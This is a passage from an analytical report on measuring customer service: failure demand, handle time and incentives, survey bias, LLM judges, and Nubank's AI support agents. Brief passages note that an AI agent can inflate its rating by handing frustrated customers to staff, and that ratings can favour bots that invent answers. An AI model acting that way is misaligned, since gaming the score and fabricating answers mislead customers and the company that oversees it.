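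The health-care provider estimated that the five centres would spend 18,596 of their 46,313 hours of phone time a year on such calls, or 40%. The study covers only two weeks in one region, and staff used their own judgement when filling in the form, so some of the difference between centres may come from how they filled it in. The study also counts calls from patients who rang back because no appointments were free, which more appointments might prevent but better phone service wouldn't.

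HMRC classed 72% of its calls in 2023–24 as failure demand, up from 65% in 2018–19. Its definition is broad and includes calls from customers who chase progress before a reply is due or whose own errors led to a penalty. The share can rise without HMRC failing more often. If 65 of 100 calls are failure demand and ten of the other 35 callers use the website instead, 65 of the remaining 90 calls are failure demand, which is 72%. HMRC expects the share to keep rising as more simple queries move online. A company that automates its easy contacts should track the number of failure-demand contacts per customer, because the percentage will rise even if the service doesn't get worse.

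### First-contact resolution from surveys and staff

Companies also measure first-contact resolution, the share of problems settled in one contact. Subtracting the repeat rate from 100% overstates this share, because it counts the problems of customers who gave up as settled. In the example, the subtraction gives 75% for the contained conversations, but the true figure is 60%.

Surveys can reach some of the people who gave up. HMRC's "Once and Done" measure is the share of customers who say they were able to do what they needed on the day they made contact. In the first 11 months of 2023–24 it was 84% overall, 88% for digital services and 71% for calls that an adviser handled. Digital services probably score higher partly because they get simpler queries. The timing of the question also matters, because many customers, like the woman with the missing parcel, don't know on the same day whether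 the answer worked.

Workers' own reports have the same weakness. A worker who ticks "resolved" at the end of a call is predicting that the solution will work, and usually doesn't find out whether it did. The Finnish staff had an easier task because they were recording why a patient had called, and they could ask the patient.

A survey asking customers whether their problem was solved is more useful if the company sends it after the repeat period has ended and links the answers to its contact records. The company can then identify customers who say their problem isn't solved but never came back, whom the repeat rate misses. It can also count customers who returned even though their problem was solved, perhaps only to check on progress.

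In 2023–24, 71% of the callers HMRC surveyed after speaking to an adviser said they had got what they needed, while HMRC classed 72% of its calls as failure demand. Both figures can be true because the survey measured how the call ended, while the classification was based on why the customer had to call.

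## Handle time and what happens when staff are rewarded for it

A repeat contact uses staff time whenever a support worker answers it, so a company can combine the repeat rate with handle time to find out how much labour it takes to settle a problem. Many companies look at handle time alone, and some reward staff for keeping it short.

### What handle time is for

Managers use handle time to work out how many people to schedule. If 120 calls arrive in an hour and each takes six minutes, that is 720 minutes of work, enough to keep 12 workers busy without a pause. The centre needs more than 12, because calls arrive unevenly and a queue that builds up in a busy spell would never clear. The standard queueing formula, Erlang C, assumes that calls arrive at random and callers never hang up. With 14 workers, it gives an average wait of 87 seconds.

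Small changes in handle time have a large effect on that wait. If the same 120 calls took five minutes each, callers would wait only 13 seconds on average with 14 workers. A manager with a long queue therefore has good reason to want shorter calls, as long as they still solve callers' problems.

### Labour per solved problem

Let r be the chance that a contact leads to another contact about the same problem. Every problem takes at least one contact, a share r of them take a second, r² take a third, and so on. The average number of contacts per problem is

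1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If each contact takes T minutes of a worker's time, then

labour per solved problem = T ÷ (1 − r)

If calls last six minutes and 20% of them are repeats, a solved problem takes 6 ÷ 0.80 = 7.5 minutes of labour. If the company then presses its staff to be quicker, and calls fall to five minutes but repeats rise to 36%, a solved problem takes 5 ÷ 0.64 = 7.8 minutes. Handle time has fallen by 17%, but labour per solved problem has risen by 4%.

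The table shows what this does to a centre that receives 96 new problems an hour.

| | 6-minute calls | 5-minute calls, repeats unchanged | 5-minute calls, repeats up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat rate | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Calls an hour, including repeats | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| Work arriving each hour | 12 hours | 10 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Labour per solved problem | 7.5 minutes | 6.25 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
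| Average wait with 14 workers | 87 seconds | 13 seconds | 118 seconds |

A manager who plans from handle time alone expects the results in the middle column but gets those in the last column. The queue is then longer than before, which the manager may see as a reason to shorten calls further.

Shorter calls save labour only if T falls by a larger proportion than 1 − r, the share of contacts that resolve the issue. In this example, the saving would have disappeared once that share fell from 80% to 67%. It fell to 64%, so the shorter calls used more labour overall. Longer calls can save labour if they reduce repeats from 20% to 15%, as long as they add less than about 22 seconds to each six-minute call.

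The formula's derivation treats r as the same after every contact, although repeat contacts cluster around the hardest problems. The formula still holds if the company calculates r as the share of *all* contacts that lead to another, and T as the average over all contacts, because it then equals total time divided by the number of problems. In the earlier example, where only one customer in ten had to come back, five of the 15 chats led to another, so r is a third and the formula correctly gives 1.5 chats per customer. A company that looked only at first chats would put r at a tenth and get 1.1.

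The formula also assumes that everyone whose problem is unsolved comes back. If a share g of contacts end with the customer giving up, labour per solved problem is T ÷ (1 − r − g). Suppose that in the hurried centre, 30% of contacts lead to a repeat and 6% end in giving up. The simple formula gives 5 ÷ 0.70 = 7.1 minutes, which looks like a saving on the original 7.5, but the true figure is still 5 ÷ 0.64 = 7.8 minutes.

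Customers who call only to check on progress raise r even though nobody served them badly. Their calls still take staff time, so the formula still counts labour correctly, but it can't be used to tell whose fault the extra calls are. T also excludes the paid time workers spend idle between calls.

The reciprocal of this quantity, (1 − r) ÷ T, is the number of problems a worker resolves per minute. De Véricourt and Zhou (2005) modelled a call centre whose callers return if a worker doesn't resolve their problem, and found conditions under which the company should send each call to the available worker with the highest rate. By this measure, a fast worker whose callers often return can rank below a slower worker whose callers return less often.

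### What the average hides

Handle time depends on the customer as well as the worker. Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov (2019) analysed 145,995 service chats and found that workers took longer to reply when customers presented more information or more emotion, both between chats and within a single chat. Ranking workers by speed will therefore penalise those who get a run of angry customers with complicated bills.

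Handle time also combines the conversation with the after-call work, or wrap-up. *Impact of Motivation and Workload on Service Time Components* (Ashkanani, Dunford and Mumford, 2022) measures the two separately at a US healthcare call centre where 82 workers took about 110,000 calls in March and April 2017. The average call kept the patient on the line for 234 seconds and needed 55 seconds of wrap-up. Managers generally want wrap-up to be short at all times, because the worker can't take another call until it is done and a slow wrap-up doesn't help the patient. They want short conversations only when other callers are waiting. When it is quiet, they would rather the worker spend an extra minute making sure the patient has what she needs.

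The researchers also surveyed 64 of the workers about why they did the job, and compared those who mainly enjoyed the work with those who mainly wanted the money. Everyone earned an hourly wage, with little financial reward for speed. The workers who enjoyed the job spent about 35% longer talking to patients than the others did in quiet periods, but only 5% longer in busy ones. Their wrap-up was about 15% faster in quiet periods and 161% faster in busy ones.

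These workers did what managers want, but it hardly showed in their total handle time. That total stayed about the same at every workload because the shorter conversations offset the longer wrap-up. The workers who wanted the money had a shorter total in quiet periods because they spent less time with patients, so a manager who ranked staff by handle time in a quiet month would have put the wrong group first. The call records don't show whether patients got what they needed, so we can't tell from this study whether the longer conversations were better.

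Workload also affects how quickly staff work. Across the whole centre, wrap-up grew longer as each worker's share of calls rose, and shortened again only when the centre was very busy. Tan and Netessine (2014) found a similar turning point among waiters in a restaurant chain. As waiters took on more tables, they first put more effort into selling and served more slowly. Past a certain workload, they sold less and worked faster. So if a bot reduces the number of calls reaching staff, their handle time may change even if the calls they take are no different from before.

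In chat, a company can cut labour without shortening any conversation by giving each worker several customers at once. Two ten-minute chats handled at the same time take five minutes of labour each. *When More Is Less*, by Goes and colleagues, examines this practice at a large US service firm, using server logs, chat transcripts and customer surveys. Customers couldn't see how many other chats a worker had open. When workers had more chats open, customers waited longer for replies and workers resolved fewer problems, and both effects lowered satisfaction. In the formula, T falls and r is likely to rise, so the company has to measure both to know whether it has saved anything.

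### When slower service is better service

*Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Paç and Veeraraghavan, 2011) models a service that is worth more to the customer the longer the provider spends on it, but longer service also makes other customers wait longer. Customers weigh quality, delay and price when they decide whether to queue. The simplest queueing models instead treat a service as a fixed amount of work, so faster is always better.

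A simplified version with one worker shows the trade-off. Suppose λ customers arrive each hour and the worker can serve μ an hour. With random arrivals and service times, a customer spends 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours on average waiting and being served. Let c be the cost to her of an hour of that time, and let α be the value the service loses each time the worker speeds up by one customer an hour. The speed that leaves her best off is

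μ = λ + √(c ÷ α)

If six customers arrive each hour, their time is worth $16 an hour, and α is $1, the best speed is ten customers an hour, or six minutes each. For a disputed insurance claim, where rushing does more harm, α might be $4, and the best speed is eight an hour, or 7.5 minutes each. For a password reset, α might be 25 cents, and the best speed is 14 an hour, or just over four minutes each, so a single handle-time target can't suit all three cases.

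*Speed–Quality Trade-Offs in a Dynamic Model* (Kostami and Rajagopalan, 2014) models a firm whose speed in one period affects how many customers want its service in the next, so hurrying increases output now but may reduce demand later. Oliva and Sterman (2001) model a related process in which staff under pressure cut corners until lower quality becomes normal.

These models fit customer service only partly. They describe firms that charge for the service, and the dynamic model describes a monopolist. A customer with a missing parcel pays nothing for the call and can't take the problem to a competitor's call centre. The company bears the labour cost and may not notice the harm from poor service until the customer shops elsewhere.

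Extra time also helps the caller only if the worker spends it on the problem rather than waiting for a screen to load. For some requests, a prompt answer is most of what the customer wants. *Does haste always make waste?* (2018) proposes a category of "speed-intensive" services for such cases and argues that quantity and quality should rise together in them. Checking whether an order has shipped is probably one of these services.

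### Why paying for speed can lower quality

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows why an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better not to tie pay to that part. In a call centre, the phone system measures speed almost perfectly, but care, such as checking that a refund has gone through, is hard to measure.

Suppose a worker on a flat wage divides her effort between speed and care. Most people would rather do some work than none, but effort becomes tiring beyond a certain point, so she works moderately hard. She doesn't mind how she divides her effort, so she has no reason to refuse if her manager asks for a balance.

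Now the company adds a bonus for speed. Moving effort from care to speed earns her money and is no more tiring, so she keeps moving it until none goes into care. She also works harder overall, until any more effort would tire her by more than the bonus is worth. Even a small bonus moves all her effort away from care. If care matters enough to the company, a flat wage is better than any bonus for speed.

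The result is extreme because it assumes that speed and care tire the worker equally and that she cares only about pay and effort. A worker who takes pride in helping people will still take some care even with a bonus for speed. The argument is also weaker if the company can measure care well enough to pay for it too, or if the same effort improves both. For example, a worker who learns the billing system thoroughly will answer faster and make fewer mistakes.

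### What happened when companies changed the reward

One insurer tried to solve the problem by paying for several things at once. In *Pay and performance in a customer service centre*, Aarbu and Torsvik (2006) followed its phone centre of 130 to 140 staff from 2000 until the end of 2004. The company introduced the bonus in 2001 to raise sales. Managers worried that staff would neglect callers who weren't buying, so they added two more measures: calls answered per hour logged on to the phone system, and customer ratings. Teams that beat their sales target got a bonus, and the teams that ranked best on the other two measures got up to four times as much.

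Sales rose, but staff could also raise their calls per hour without answering more calls. A worker who answers 35 calls in five logged-on hours averages seven an hour. If she logs off for a quiet hour in which she would have taken three calls, she averages 32 ÷ 4 = 8, and those three callers wait for somebody else. In late 2002 and late 2003, staff were logged on for less time, so their calls per hour rose even though they answered fewer calls, and customers waited longer.

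In 2004 managers dropped the calls-per-hour measure and then brought it back in a much weaker form. Staff then spent about 15% more time logged on than the earlier trend predicted. This closely fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument, but managers also tied more of the sales bonus to individual results that year, so weakening the measure may not account for the whole increase.

Staff also adjusted to other details of the scheme. When the insurer bought another company's customer contracts, staff were reluctant to transfer them into the database until managers agreed to count each transfer as a sale. Managers kept adding measures, including one for discounts and one for paperwork mistakes, as they found or suspected new side effects.

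*Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) examines nearly the opposite change at a phone company in the Netherlands. Until March 2011, each worker's bonus depended on an annual appraisal in which handle time and customer satisfaction usually counted most. From April, eligible workers could earn a bonus of up to 12% of their quarterly wages based only on customer ratings. To collect the ratings, the company called back randomly chosen customers and asked how likely they were to recommend it. The study followed 388 workers and compared those who got the individual bonus with those who shared a bonus based on their department's ratings.

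On average, the bonus didn't change ratings, and calls became about 25 seconds longer, from an average of roughly five and a half minutes. The researchers also ranked workers on both their ratings and their speed before the change. Workers in the upper half raised their ratings by about 11% without taking longer on calls. Workers in the lower half took about 38 seconds longer, and their ratings didn't improve.

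When the company stopped rewarding speed, the lower half of its staff slowed down without making customers any happier. Clemens and Sauermann suggest that these workers either tried to reach the rating targets and failed, or eased off on speed because it was no longer rewarded. The finding about call length is less secure than the one about ratings, because the two groups' handle times had already moved apart in some months before the change. Even so, it is a reason not to treat longer calls as a sign of better service. In the upper half, ratings rose with no loss of speed, which the simplest form of the multitask argument doesn't allow for.

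Competition between workers can cause problems other than neglect. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) reports a field experiment with more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to charity donors. Paying workers for outperforming their colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. These workers were raising money, so the experiment shows how call-centre staff can respond to competitive pay but doesn't measure what happens to customers with problems.

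Companies can also shorten calls by training staff instead of paying them for speed, since someone who knows where to find the answer can be quicker without leaving anything out. De Grip and Sauermann (2012) randomly assigned workers at a Dutch call centre to a training programme. They found that the training raised performance, measured from handle time, by about 10%, with no sign that quality had suffered.

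*Human Resource Management, Service Quality, and Economic Performance in Call Centers* (Batt and Moynihan, 2006) compared 64 call centres of one US telephone company, matching a survey of 1,243 employees with company records. Customers were more satisfied at centres where staff had more freedom to make decisions such as waiving a late fee, and where managers more often gave small rewards for good work. Training was less strongly linked to satisfaction. None of these practices was associated with call length.

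A centre whose calls lasted 32 seconds longer than average took in an estimated $5 more per call than the $77 average. At the staff's average salary, those 32 seconds cost roughly 20 cents in wages. This is a comparison between centres, not a trial, and the link between call length and revenue appears only after adjusting for region; the raw correlation is close to zero. The staff were also selling phone packages, and a longer call gives a worker more time to sell. A company whose callers mostly complain about parcels shouldn't expect the same return.

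None of these studies randomly assigned customer service staff to a bonus or target for short calls and then counted repeat contacts. A company could run that trial by giving the bonus or target to a random half of its teams, routing calls to all teams in the same way, and comparing T ÷ (1 − r) between the two halves after the repeat period has ended.

### When software has no handle time

An AI agent uses no support worker's time, so T is zero for every contact it finishes, and labour per solved problem stays at zero however often the customer has to come back to it. After a bad answer from a worker, the company pays for another six-minute call, but after one from the AI agent it pays perhaps 40 cents for another automated call. At that price, automated calls cost the company 50 cents per problem if 20% of them lead to another, and $1 if 60% do. Both are far below the $7.16 cost of a live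 call, so the company has much less financial reason to get the answer right first time, unless customers ask for a person or take their business elsewhere.

An AI agent also has less reason to hurry, because it can talk to many customers at once and one long conversation doesn't lengthen anyone else's wait. This removes most of the trade-off in the queueing models. The agent can spend 20 minutes explaining a bill to someone who needs that long, which few call centres could afford to do with staff.

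Customers still have to spend their own time, which the formula can also measure if T is the number of minutes a contact takes the customer. If calls last two minutes and 60% lead to a repeat call, a customer spends 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 minutes per problem on average. That total is short, but it is spread over an average of two and a half calls, perhaps days apart. A company that uses AI agents should therefore report how many contacts and days customers need to get a problem settled.

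The people who configure customer service software can neglect one task to earn a bonus on another, even though the software itself doesn't. If a company judges them only on containment, they have a reason to neglect whatever containment doesn't measure, just as a worker with a speed bonus has a reason to neglect care.

For the remaining support staff, handle time can mislead in the other direction. In the earlier example, customers brought 10,000 problems to the bot and 5,500 of them reached staff. Suppose staff calls took six minutes before the bot and take eight now that it handles the easy ones, and that 20% of calls are repeats in both cases. Each problem that reaches staff now takes 10 minutes including repeats, or 55,000 minutes in total per period. All but the 900 customers who gave up get their problems solved, so labour per solved problem is about six minutes, down from 7.5. Handle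 time has risen by a third while labour per solved problem has fallen by 19%.

A worker using an AI assistant still handles the contact, so T still matters. An assistant that only drafts the notes shortens the wrap-up, which made up 19% of handle time at the healthcare centre that Ashkanani and colleagues studied, so it could cut handle time there by at most 19%. A company that records conversation and wrap-up times separately can see whether the assistant has only saved paperwork or workers are also spending less time with customers. If they are, the company should check the repeat rate.

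## Customer ratings, surveys and automated scoring of conversations

Contact records can show how long a customer waited and whether she came back, but not what she thought of the service. Most companies find that out with a short survey after the contact. Some now also have a language model read every conversation and estimate how satisfied the customer was.

### Who answers the survey

Customers leave most chats unrated. Alibaba's customers rated 17% of chats in Wang and colleagues' trial. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) reports that Samsung's customers rated 16%, and *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports 6% at a consumer-goods company.

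A low response rate can bias a survey when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose that 700 of a company's 1,000 customers are satisfied. If 20% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the rest answer the survey, the company gets 140 responses from satisfied customers and 30 from the others. It then reports that 82% of customers are satisfied. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines this error, called nonresponse bias, as the population mean minus the respondents' mean, here 70 − 82 = −12 points.

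Reminders may not help, because the error depends on how much more often satisfied customers answer:

odds of satisfaction among respondents = true odds × (response rate of satisfied customers ÷ response rate of the rest)

Suppose 70% of a company's customers are satisfied, and 20% of satisfied customers answer its survey, compared with 10% of dissatisfied customers. Then 14% of all customers report being satisfied and 3% report being dissatisfied, so the measured satisfaction rate is 82%. It stays at 82% if reminders double both response rates. Without reminders, and with no information about the customers who don't respond, the company can conclude only that the true share is between 14% and 97%.

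A company could still track changes over time if the bias were constant, but automation can change the bias. Suppose a new bot leads more unhappy customers to close the window before the survey appears, and their response rate falls from 10% to 5%. Now 140 of the 155 respondents are satisfied, or 90%. Measured satisfaction has risen by eight points although no customer is happier, and the overall response rate has fallen by only 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues checked for this in their Alibaba trial and found similar response rates with and without the AI agent. That makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since different kinds of customer may have answered in each group.

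Some evidence suggests that satisfied customers are more likely to leave ratings. Park and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise dissatisfied customers in Samsung's rated chats, then ran it on the unrated ones. Among customers who left a rating, 80% were neutral or positive. Among those who didn't, the network estimated that 46% were. Hong and Potteiger, who work for the analytics firm Dimension Labs, had a language model score 8,880 chats and calls from 1 to 5. The conversations that customers had rated averaged 3.62 on the model's scale, and the rest averaged 2.91.

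Neither study could ask the customers who left no rating, so both estimates of the gap between rated and unrated conversations assume that the model scores the two groups equally accurately. In the consumer-goods data, most ratings came from chat, while the unrated conversations included phone calls, so part of that gap may reflect the difference between chat and phone.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) analyses a survey of US government staff about their employer. The share of respondents who were not satisfied fell from just under 35% when the survey opened to just under 27% by the time it closed, because unhappy employees tended to answer early. Customers may behave differently, but if a company checks its results after one day in one month and after two weeks in the next, they could change only because of the timing.

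Surveys of the general public can reach people who closed the chat window. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) reports a Qualtrics survey in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. Such a survey covers many companies, so it can't measure how well one company's bot performs.

### What customers are rating

The timing of a survey determines what the customer rates. Suppose a customer asks a bot about a missing parcel on Monday evening, then speaks to a worker by phone on Friday. If surveyed on Monday, she might give four stars for a quick, polite answer. If surveyed after Friday's call, she might give five stars, but for the worker only. A company that surveys customers only after a worker closes the contact therefore collects no ratings of its bot's failures.

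Customers' ratings also depend on the answer they got, even when the person giving it had no choice. Huang and Sudhir (2021), in *The Causal Effect of Service Satisfaction on Customer Loyalty*, used surveys from about 42,000 people who phoned a large credit-card company in January 2009. The average rating was 4.28 out of 5, but it was 3.24 among callers who asked to change their interest rate and 4.54 among those who wanted an unfamiliar charge explained. Callers asking for a rate change gave lower ratings when the company refused. A worker or bot that gets more of these calls will look worse than others. Comparing ratings within each type of request removes much of this difference.

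Satisfaction ratings can penalize AI agents for saying they can't answer, even when they should say so. In the experiments in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up answers, and least satisfied when the AI declined to answer. Explaining why it declined helped only when the AI rarely did so. A company that chooses between two bots on ratings alone may therefore pick one that makes up a refund policy over one that says it doesn't know.

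Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) describes research into whether surveys lead employees to favour visible friendliness over technical quality, which customers find harder to judge.

### Which measures predict satisfaction and loyalty

In *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the call center*, Feinberg, Kim and colleagues (2000) found that, of the many figures call centres record, only the percentage of calls closed on first contact and average abandonment had a significant influence on caller satisfaction, and the influence was weak. In *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the banking/financial services call center*, Feinberg, Hokama and colleagues (2002) found that none of the factors that mattered in other industries was significant in banks. These findings give little support to the assumption, which companies often make,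 that better operational figures mean happier customers.

*Call Center Operational Performance Indicators and Customer Satisfaction* (Oliveira and Joia, 2011) examined call centres serving a Brazilian telecoms company. First-contact resolution was again related to satisfaction, as was the time workers spent on follow-up work after a call. First-contact resolution is the only measure that recurs across these studies, which is a reason to prefer it to the others, but a company can't substitute it for customers' opinions.

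Links like these can look weak because ratings are noisy. Two equally satisfied customers may tick 4 and 5, and this random variation hides part of any real relationship. To get around this, Huang and Sudhir used the fact that callers to the credit-card company spoke to whichever qualified worker was free, so some reached a better one by chance. They measured each worker's skill from surveys in other months, then compared what happened to customers who had reached better or worse workers.

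Raising satisfaction by 0.4 points on a single call cuts the chance of losing that customer over the next 18 months by an estimated 0.93 percentage points, compared with an average loss rate of 9%. A simple comparison of satisfied and dissatisfied callers gives half that effect. The larger effect is worth $15.10 in profit per customer and the smaller one $7.70, so a company using the simple comparison would spend too little on service. The effect was greater for difficult calls, which staff still handle when software takes the easy ones.

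Better workers probably also solve more problems, so the estimate is best read as the value of better service. A worker who raises her score by asking callers for a five is unlikely to get the same result. Customers who give good ratings may also still leave. People who phoned to cancel a card rated those calls 4.23 on average, but 60% of their cards were gone within 18 months. Ratings and repeat contacts don't always change together either, as Wang and colleagues' trial showed.

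### Scoring every conversation with a language model

A model can score conversations with customers who never answer a survey. The company first writes a *rubric*, a set of questions with rules for answering them. People use it to label a sample of conversations, and the model, often called a *judge*, labels the same sample. The company compares the two sets of labels, clarifies the rubric where they differ, and then uses the judge to score all the conversations.

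Automated scores depend heavily on the wording of the rubric. Under one rubric in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), the model should answer yes if the customer had a positive or neutral experience, with no sign of dissatisfaction at the end of the call. A polite call could pass even if the customer's problem was not solved.

Companies often report how often the judge and the human labels agree, but that percentage can mislead. If people label 80 of 100 conversations as solved, a judge that answers "solved" every time agrees with them 80% of the time while detecting nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

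κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that always answers "solved", p_o and p_e are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. Now take a judge that makes some distinctions:

| | People: solved | People: not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: solved | 72 | 8 |
| Judge: not solved | 8 | 12 |

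They agree on 84 conversations, so p_o is 0.84. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. Agreement is only four points higher, but this judge finds 12 of the 20 unsolved problems.

Human raters don't agree perfectly with each other either, so a kappa of 1 is an unrealistic target. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between human raters on 1,994 items, and 27 of the 54 models tested also reached that level. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model labelled features of the chats such as the customer's initial mood and the worker's empathy. After the researchers added rules, such as not counting a standard apology alone as high empathy, the model's kappa against human labels was between 0.82 and 1.00.

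Judging the quality of a conversation is harder than identifying things a reader can see in the text. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), which covers reviews of software interfaces, an automated judge had a false-positive rate of 43%. Its kappa, a measure of agreement, reached 0.48 after an adjustment, compared with 0.72 between human experts. A newer model reached 0.59. Park and colleagues compared their neural network with three human coders on 100 unrated chats and found an agreement score of 0.30, which makes their estimate for customers who left no rating quite uncertain.

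High agreement doesn't show that a judge is right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which 15 human experts tried to predict the results of A/B tests, which randomly show people one of two versions. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (κ = 0.53), but their predictions matched the real results no better than chance (κ = −0.03). People who label transcripts could also agree with each other and be wrong, so a company should also check its judge against order records, repeat contacts and customers' own ratings.

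Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of scoring, has run two tests of it against customers' ratings. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) used a language model to estimate satisfaction in 70,450 support conversations at a fundraising platform. Where customers had left a rating, the estimate's correlation with it was 0.47, compared with 0.36 for sentiment analysis, which measures only the tone of the customer's words. The estimate was also 91% accurate at separating good ratings from bad ones, but 91% of the ratings were good, so labelling every customer satisfied would have been equally accurate.

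The judge found only 31% of the customers who gave low ratings, and it wrongly flagged 3% of the others. It therefore flagged about 5.5% of rated conversations when 9% had low ratings. A company that knows both error rates can correct the figure:

true share = (share flagged − 0.03) ÷ (0.31 − 0.03)

If the share flagged rises from 5.5% to 7.2%, the true share of unhappy customers has risen from 9% to 15%. Without the correction, a serious decline would look small. The formula works only while the error rates stay the same, and a new bot that writes more politely could change them, so the company should label a fresh sample after each major change to the bot.

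Hong and Potteiger found a higher correlation, 0.65, and read the 83 chats where the model's and the customer's scores differed by two points or more. In 23 of them, the model gave a high score to a polished conversation that left the customer's task unfinished. In one, the customer asked where to buy a product, and the assistant kept offering guidance. The model scored that chat 4 and the customer scored it 1.

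In another 29 conversations, the customer gave the higher score. One customer whose order had arrived incomplete gave a five to an assistant that could only take down the details, while the model gave it a two. The item was still missing, so a company that wants to know whether problems are solved has reason to trust the model's score there. The customer's score was the better guide for the polished conversations.

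### Nubank's judges and its live ratings

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the online bank Nubank used judges to develop AI agents and then tested the agents on customers. The main case is an agent that answers people asking where their new bank card is. It can look up the delivery and order a replacement.

Nubank built five judges, each of which answers one question about a conversation. Three operations analysts labelled between 90 and 888 conversations for each question and wrote down their reasons, and the majority view became the correct answer. A program called GEPA then tuned the judge's instructions. In each round, a stronger model studied the judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons and proposed a revision. The researchers kept 30% of the labelled conversations out of the tuning for a final test. The paper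 gives accuracy for four of the judges:

| What the judge checks | Always giving the commoner answer | First instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent fail to reissue a card? | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Did it collect the address it needed? | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Did it check the delivery data? | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Was the reply concise? | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The fifth judge checks whether the resolution was complete. Of the checks, this comes closest to measuring whether the customer's problem was solved, but the paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy.

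The address judge shows why tuning helps. Its first instructions were about 12 lines long and did worse than always giving the same answer, because the judge marked the agent down for not collecting an address from customers who didn't need a new card or had confirmed the address on file. The tuned version has about 80 lines and first checks whether the agent needed an address. But it was tested on only 27 conversations (30% of 90) and got 24 right (89%), three more than always giving the same answer would have. With so few conversations, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 98%.

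Gupta and colleagues also measured kappa, but between different models using the same instructions. For the card-reissue question, kappa between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version was 0.00 with the original instructions, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same label. With the tuned instructions, it was 0.745. The tuned instructions were clearly less ambiguous, but two models can agree and both be wrong, so accuracy is a better measure of whether the judges are right.

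Nubank then compared versions of the agent in live use. It measured customer opinion with a *net promoter score*, usually the share of customers very likely to recommend the company minus the share unlikely to. Two of the later versions had judged failure rates 20 to 25 points below the earlier bot's, and their net promoter scores were 37 points higher. For a version whose failure rate had barely changed, the score barely rose.

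This link makes the judges useful for deciding which version of an agent to try next. It is weaker evidence that the judges measure what customers care about, because later versions also gained new abilities, such as reissuing a card, which could improve both judged failure rates and customer ratings. The rise in ratings that accompanies a drop in judged failures also differs between products. For an agent that helps with overdue debt, judged failures fell by 3.5 points and ratings rose by 40. For one that explains credit limits, two of the judged failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, and ratings rose by only 4.5.

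The live results for all five agents, in percentage points, were:

| What the agent handles | Change in self-service rate | Change in rating | AI's rating minus staff's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue debt | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Managing a card | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Explaining products | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |

The score rises by 37 points if 18.5% of respondents move from the unlikely group to the very likely one, so a 37-point gain doesn't mean that 37% more customers were pleased. The paper doesn't give the response rate, so nonresponse bias may also have affected the result.

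The card-delivery gains are relative to an earlier bot that could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff, so it couldn't order a replacement for a lost card. The trial shows that an agent able to act is much better than one that can't, but not how it compares with a support worker. The self-service rate is the share of needs that automated channels resolve without a worker, but the paper doesn't explain how Nubank confirms that a need was resolved. Some of the 29 points may therefore be extra containment.

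The last column of the table compares the agents with staff, but on different cases. The agents hand over conversations when their confidence is low or the problem falls outside their routines, so staff are rated on harder problems. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise its AI's rating by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers, and later versions of the card-delivery agent detected frustration and handed those customers over. But that agent's self-service rate rose by 29 points in the same period, so more handovers can't explain its whole gain.

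When an AI agent hands unhappy customers over to staff, it can score higher than the staff even if it satisfies fewer customers. Suppose an agent and a team of workers each start with 100 customers, and the agent satisfies 70 while the workers satisfy 85. If the agent then passes 20 of its unhappy customers to the workers, who satisfy half of them, the agent's score rises to 70 out of 80, or 88%, and the workers' score falls to 95 out of 120, or 79%. The agent now appears better than the workers, although it satisfies no more customers than before. If the company instead groups customers by where they started, 80% of those who began with the agent are satisfied, compared with 85% of those who began with a worker.

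## Setting up a fair comparison

To measure a bot's effect, a company needs to know what would have happened to the same customers in the same weeks without it. Nobody can observe that, so the company has to estimate it from customers who differ only in not having the bot. Most dashboards instead compare this quarter with last quarter, or the bot with the staff. Both comparisons are misleading when the bot changes which problems reach staff.

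### How a bot changes the staff averages

Suppose 70 of every 100 problems are easy. Workers spend four minutes on each and satisfy 90% of those customers. The other 30 are hard, take 12 minutes each and leave 60% of customers satisfied. The averages are

handle time = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 minutes

satisfaction = 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

A bot now takes 60 of the 70 easy problems. Staff keep ten easy ones and all 30 hard ones, so their average handle time rises to (10 × 4 + 30 × 12) ÷ 40 = 10 minutes and their customer satisfaction score falls to (10 × 90% + 30 × 60%) ÷ 40 = 67.5%. They handle each kind of problem as quickly and as well as before, but a manager looking at the dashboard would think they had become slower and worse.

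The bot looks good in the same table. Suppose it satisfies 85% of its customers:

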